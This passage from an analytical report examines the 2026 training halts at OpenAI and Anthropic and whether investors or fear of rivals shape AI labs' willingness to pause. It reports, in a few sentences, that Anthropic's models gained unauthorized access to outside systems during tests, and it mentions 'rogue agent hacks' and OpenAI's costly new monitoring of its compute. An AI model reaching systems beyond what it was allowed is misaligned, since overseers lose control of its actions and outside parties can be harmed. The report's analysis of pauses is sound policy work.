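OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on August 28 after setting stricter safety and security requirements. It was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. OpenAI has not published the start date of the hold on the largest run. If that hold began soon after the July incident, it lasted at most about six weeks.

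Astra's possible Critical rating gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow work on that model. On August 7 the company said it would delay development until the necessary safeguards were ready. It voluntarily told the US government about this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has not said whether its board or the SSC ordered either slowdown, or whether its executives made the decisions themselves.

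Customers could keep using OpenAI's existing products, and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations also continued. No supplier is known to have objected, and no shareholder is known to have demanded that OpenAI resume training.

Many employees wanted more caution and had already signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that an account widely believed to belong to an OpenAI researcher called the halts a possible "success story" for the letter. The mood was almost the opposite of 2023, when OpenAI's staff united against their board. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up pay during a long halt, but a board that paused in 2026 could expect some support from employees.

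OpenAI says its new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research but has not published a figure. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI spends about $23 billion a year on computing for training and experiments, so leaving all of that capacity idle for two weeks would have wasted about $0.9 billion. That is a rough upper limit, and the real amount was probably much lower, because OpenAI continued some training and could use part of the capacity for safety tests.

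The measures OpenAI adopted after the halt may end up costing more than the halt itself. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If OpenAI monitored $4.5 billion of computing a year, the monitoring would cost about $0.9 billion a year.

Anthropic also paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer, along with some cybersecurity tests, after its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. It had resumed most of the training by August 31. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the cost. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it completed the offering in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes the offering as a record.

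Anthropic was slow to disclose this halt. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. The two halts differed in scope, but Anthropic's was probably already under way when it made that claim.

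### Would investors accept a longer halt?

The lack of an investor revolt in 2026 is limited evidence that investors would tolerate a long halt. In the earlier example, a one-year delay reduced Anthropic's value by 10.7%. At the same 12% discount rate, a delay of two weeks would reduce it by 0.4%, 19 days by 0.6% and two months by 1.9%. Investors who would fight a one-year halt could therefore have ignored all of these shorter ones.

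Investors also had little chance to object to the summer's training halts. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic announced its own after most of the work had resumed. Shareholders who disliked these decisions could complain, but they had no reason to campaign for training to resume when it already had.

The known cases may also be unusually favorable. If a company considered a pause but abandoned it because an investor threatened to withdraw, neither would have much reason to disclose it. The halts took place while demand for AI was growing rapidly and suppliers were short of chips. A company with falling sales would find it harder to keep paying its suppliers and raise new money during a halt.

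Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, called the summer's halts "a good first step" but told Nolan that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable across the industry. A halt announced in advance would also better show how investors respond, because they could calculate its cost and try to prevent it. They could not do so when the companies stopped without warning.

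The cases are still good evidence that financing does not make every pause impossible. Anthropic withheld a model, moved staff away from product work and interrupted training in the same year it raised more money than ever before. OpenAI delayed its largest training run while losing billions of dollars a quarter. If their contracts had required continuous training or immediate release, at least some of these decisions would probably have led to a visible dispute.

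The evidence is thinnest for halts to research automation. OpenAI briefly stopped some AI agents from running code in its research clusters, but it did so to secure the clusters and soon restored a more limited way of doing the same work. Neither company announced that people would do the research without AI until it was safer to resume using it, so investors have never had to react to that kind of halt.

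### Money or fear of rivals?

The companies were willing to halt for a few weeks, which makes it harder to explain why Anthropic withdrew its longer-term promise. Anthropic attributes the withdrawal to its competitors, but *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* attributes it to Anthropic's finances, arguing that a company whose investors had just provided $30 billion could not stop alone while competitors raced ahead.

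The rising valuations don't show whether investors influenced the revisions. Anthropic was worth more at almost every revision than at the one before, so a change in either direction would have coincided with a higher valuation. For example, Anthropic gave the Trust more power over risk reports after its valuation had reached $380 billion, but that timing doesn't suggest that investors asked for the change.

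The timing does not show that investors demanded the change either. Anthropic announced the $30 billion investment on February 12 and published the new policy on February 24. Investors might have learned of the plan during the negotiations, but there is no public evidence that any of them made the change a condition of investing.

The policy, however, reflected concern about rivals from the beginning. Version 1.0 let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The company was then worth about $4 billion and had none of its current compute contracts.

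A better test is a decision in which making money and keeping up with rivals favored different choices. In late February 2026, around the time it dropped the commitment, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of revenue were at risk, but the refusal did not slow the development of its next model. Anthropic also gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, but it kept using the model for research.

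The April slowdown and the summer halt delayed some research, but only for weeks, and OpenAI was also holding back training that summer. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, which could have forced it to stop for much longer while its rivals continued. It has therefore given up revenue several times but avoided any commitment that might make it lose its place among the leading developers, a pattern that fear of falling behind rivals explains better than fear of losing money.

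A company could be willing to lose a $200 million contract but not to halt training for a year, which might cost $15 billion to $34 billion. Anthropic also says it would pause if its rivals verifiably did, which would delay its revenue too, but no such agreement exists, so the promise costs it no revenue today.

OpenAI kept its written commitment to halt at the Critical threshold, although it faced the same competition as Anthropic, which dropped its promise before having to apply it. This suggests that competition does not force a company to withdraw its pledge. In Astra's case, however, OpenAI's commitment led to a much shorter halt than its wording implied.

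Financial pressure and competition also overlap, because most of the possible loss in the earlier example of a one-year delay came from losing customers to rivals. But Anthropic's main argument against stopping alone would be the same if it had no outside shareholders and still faced the same rivals.
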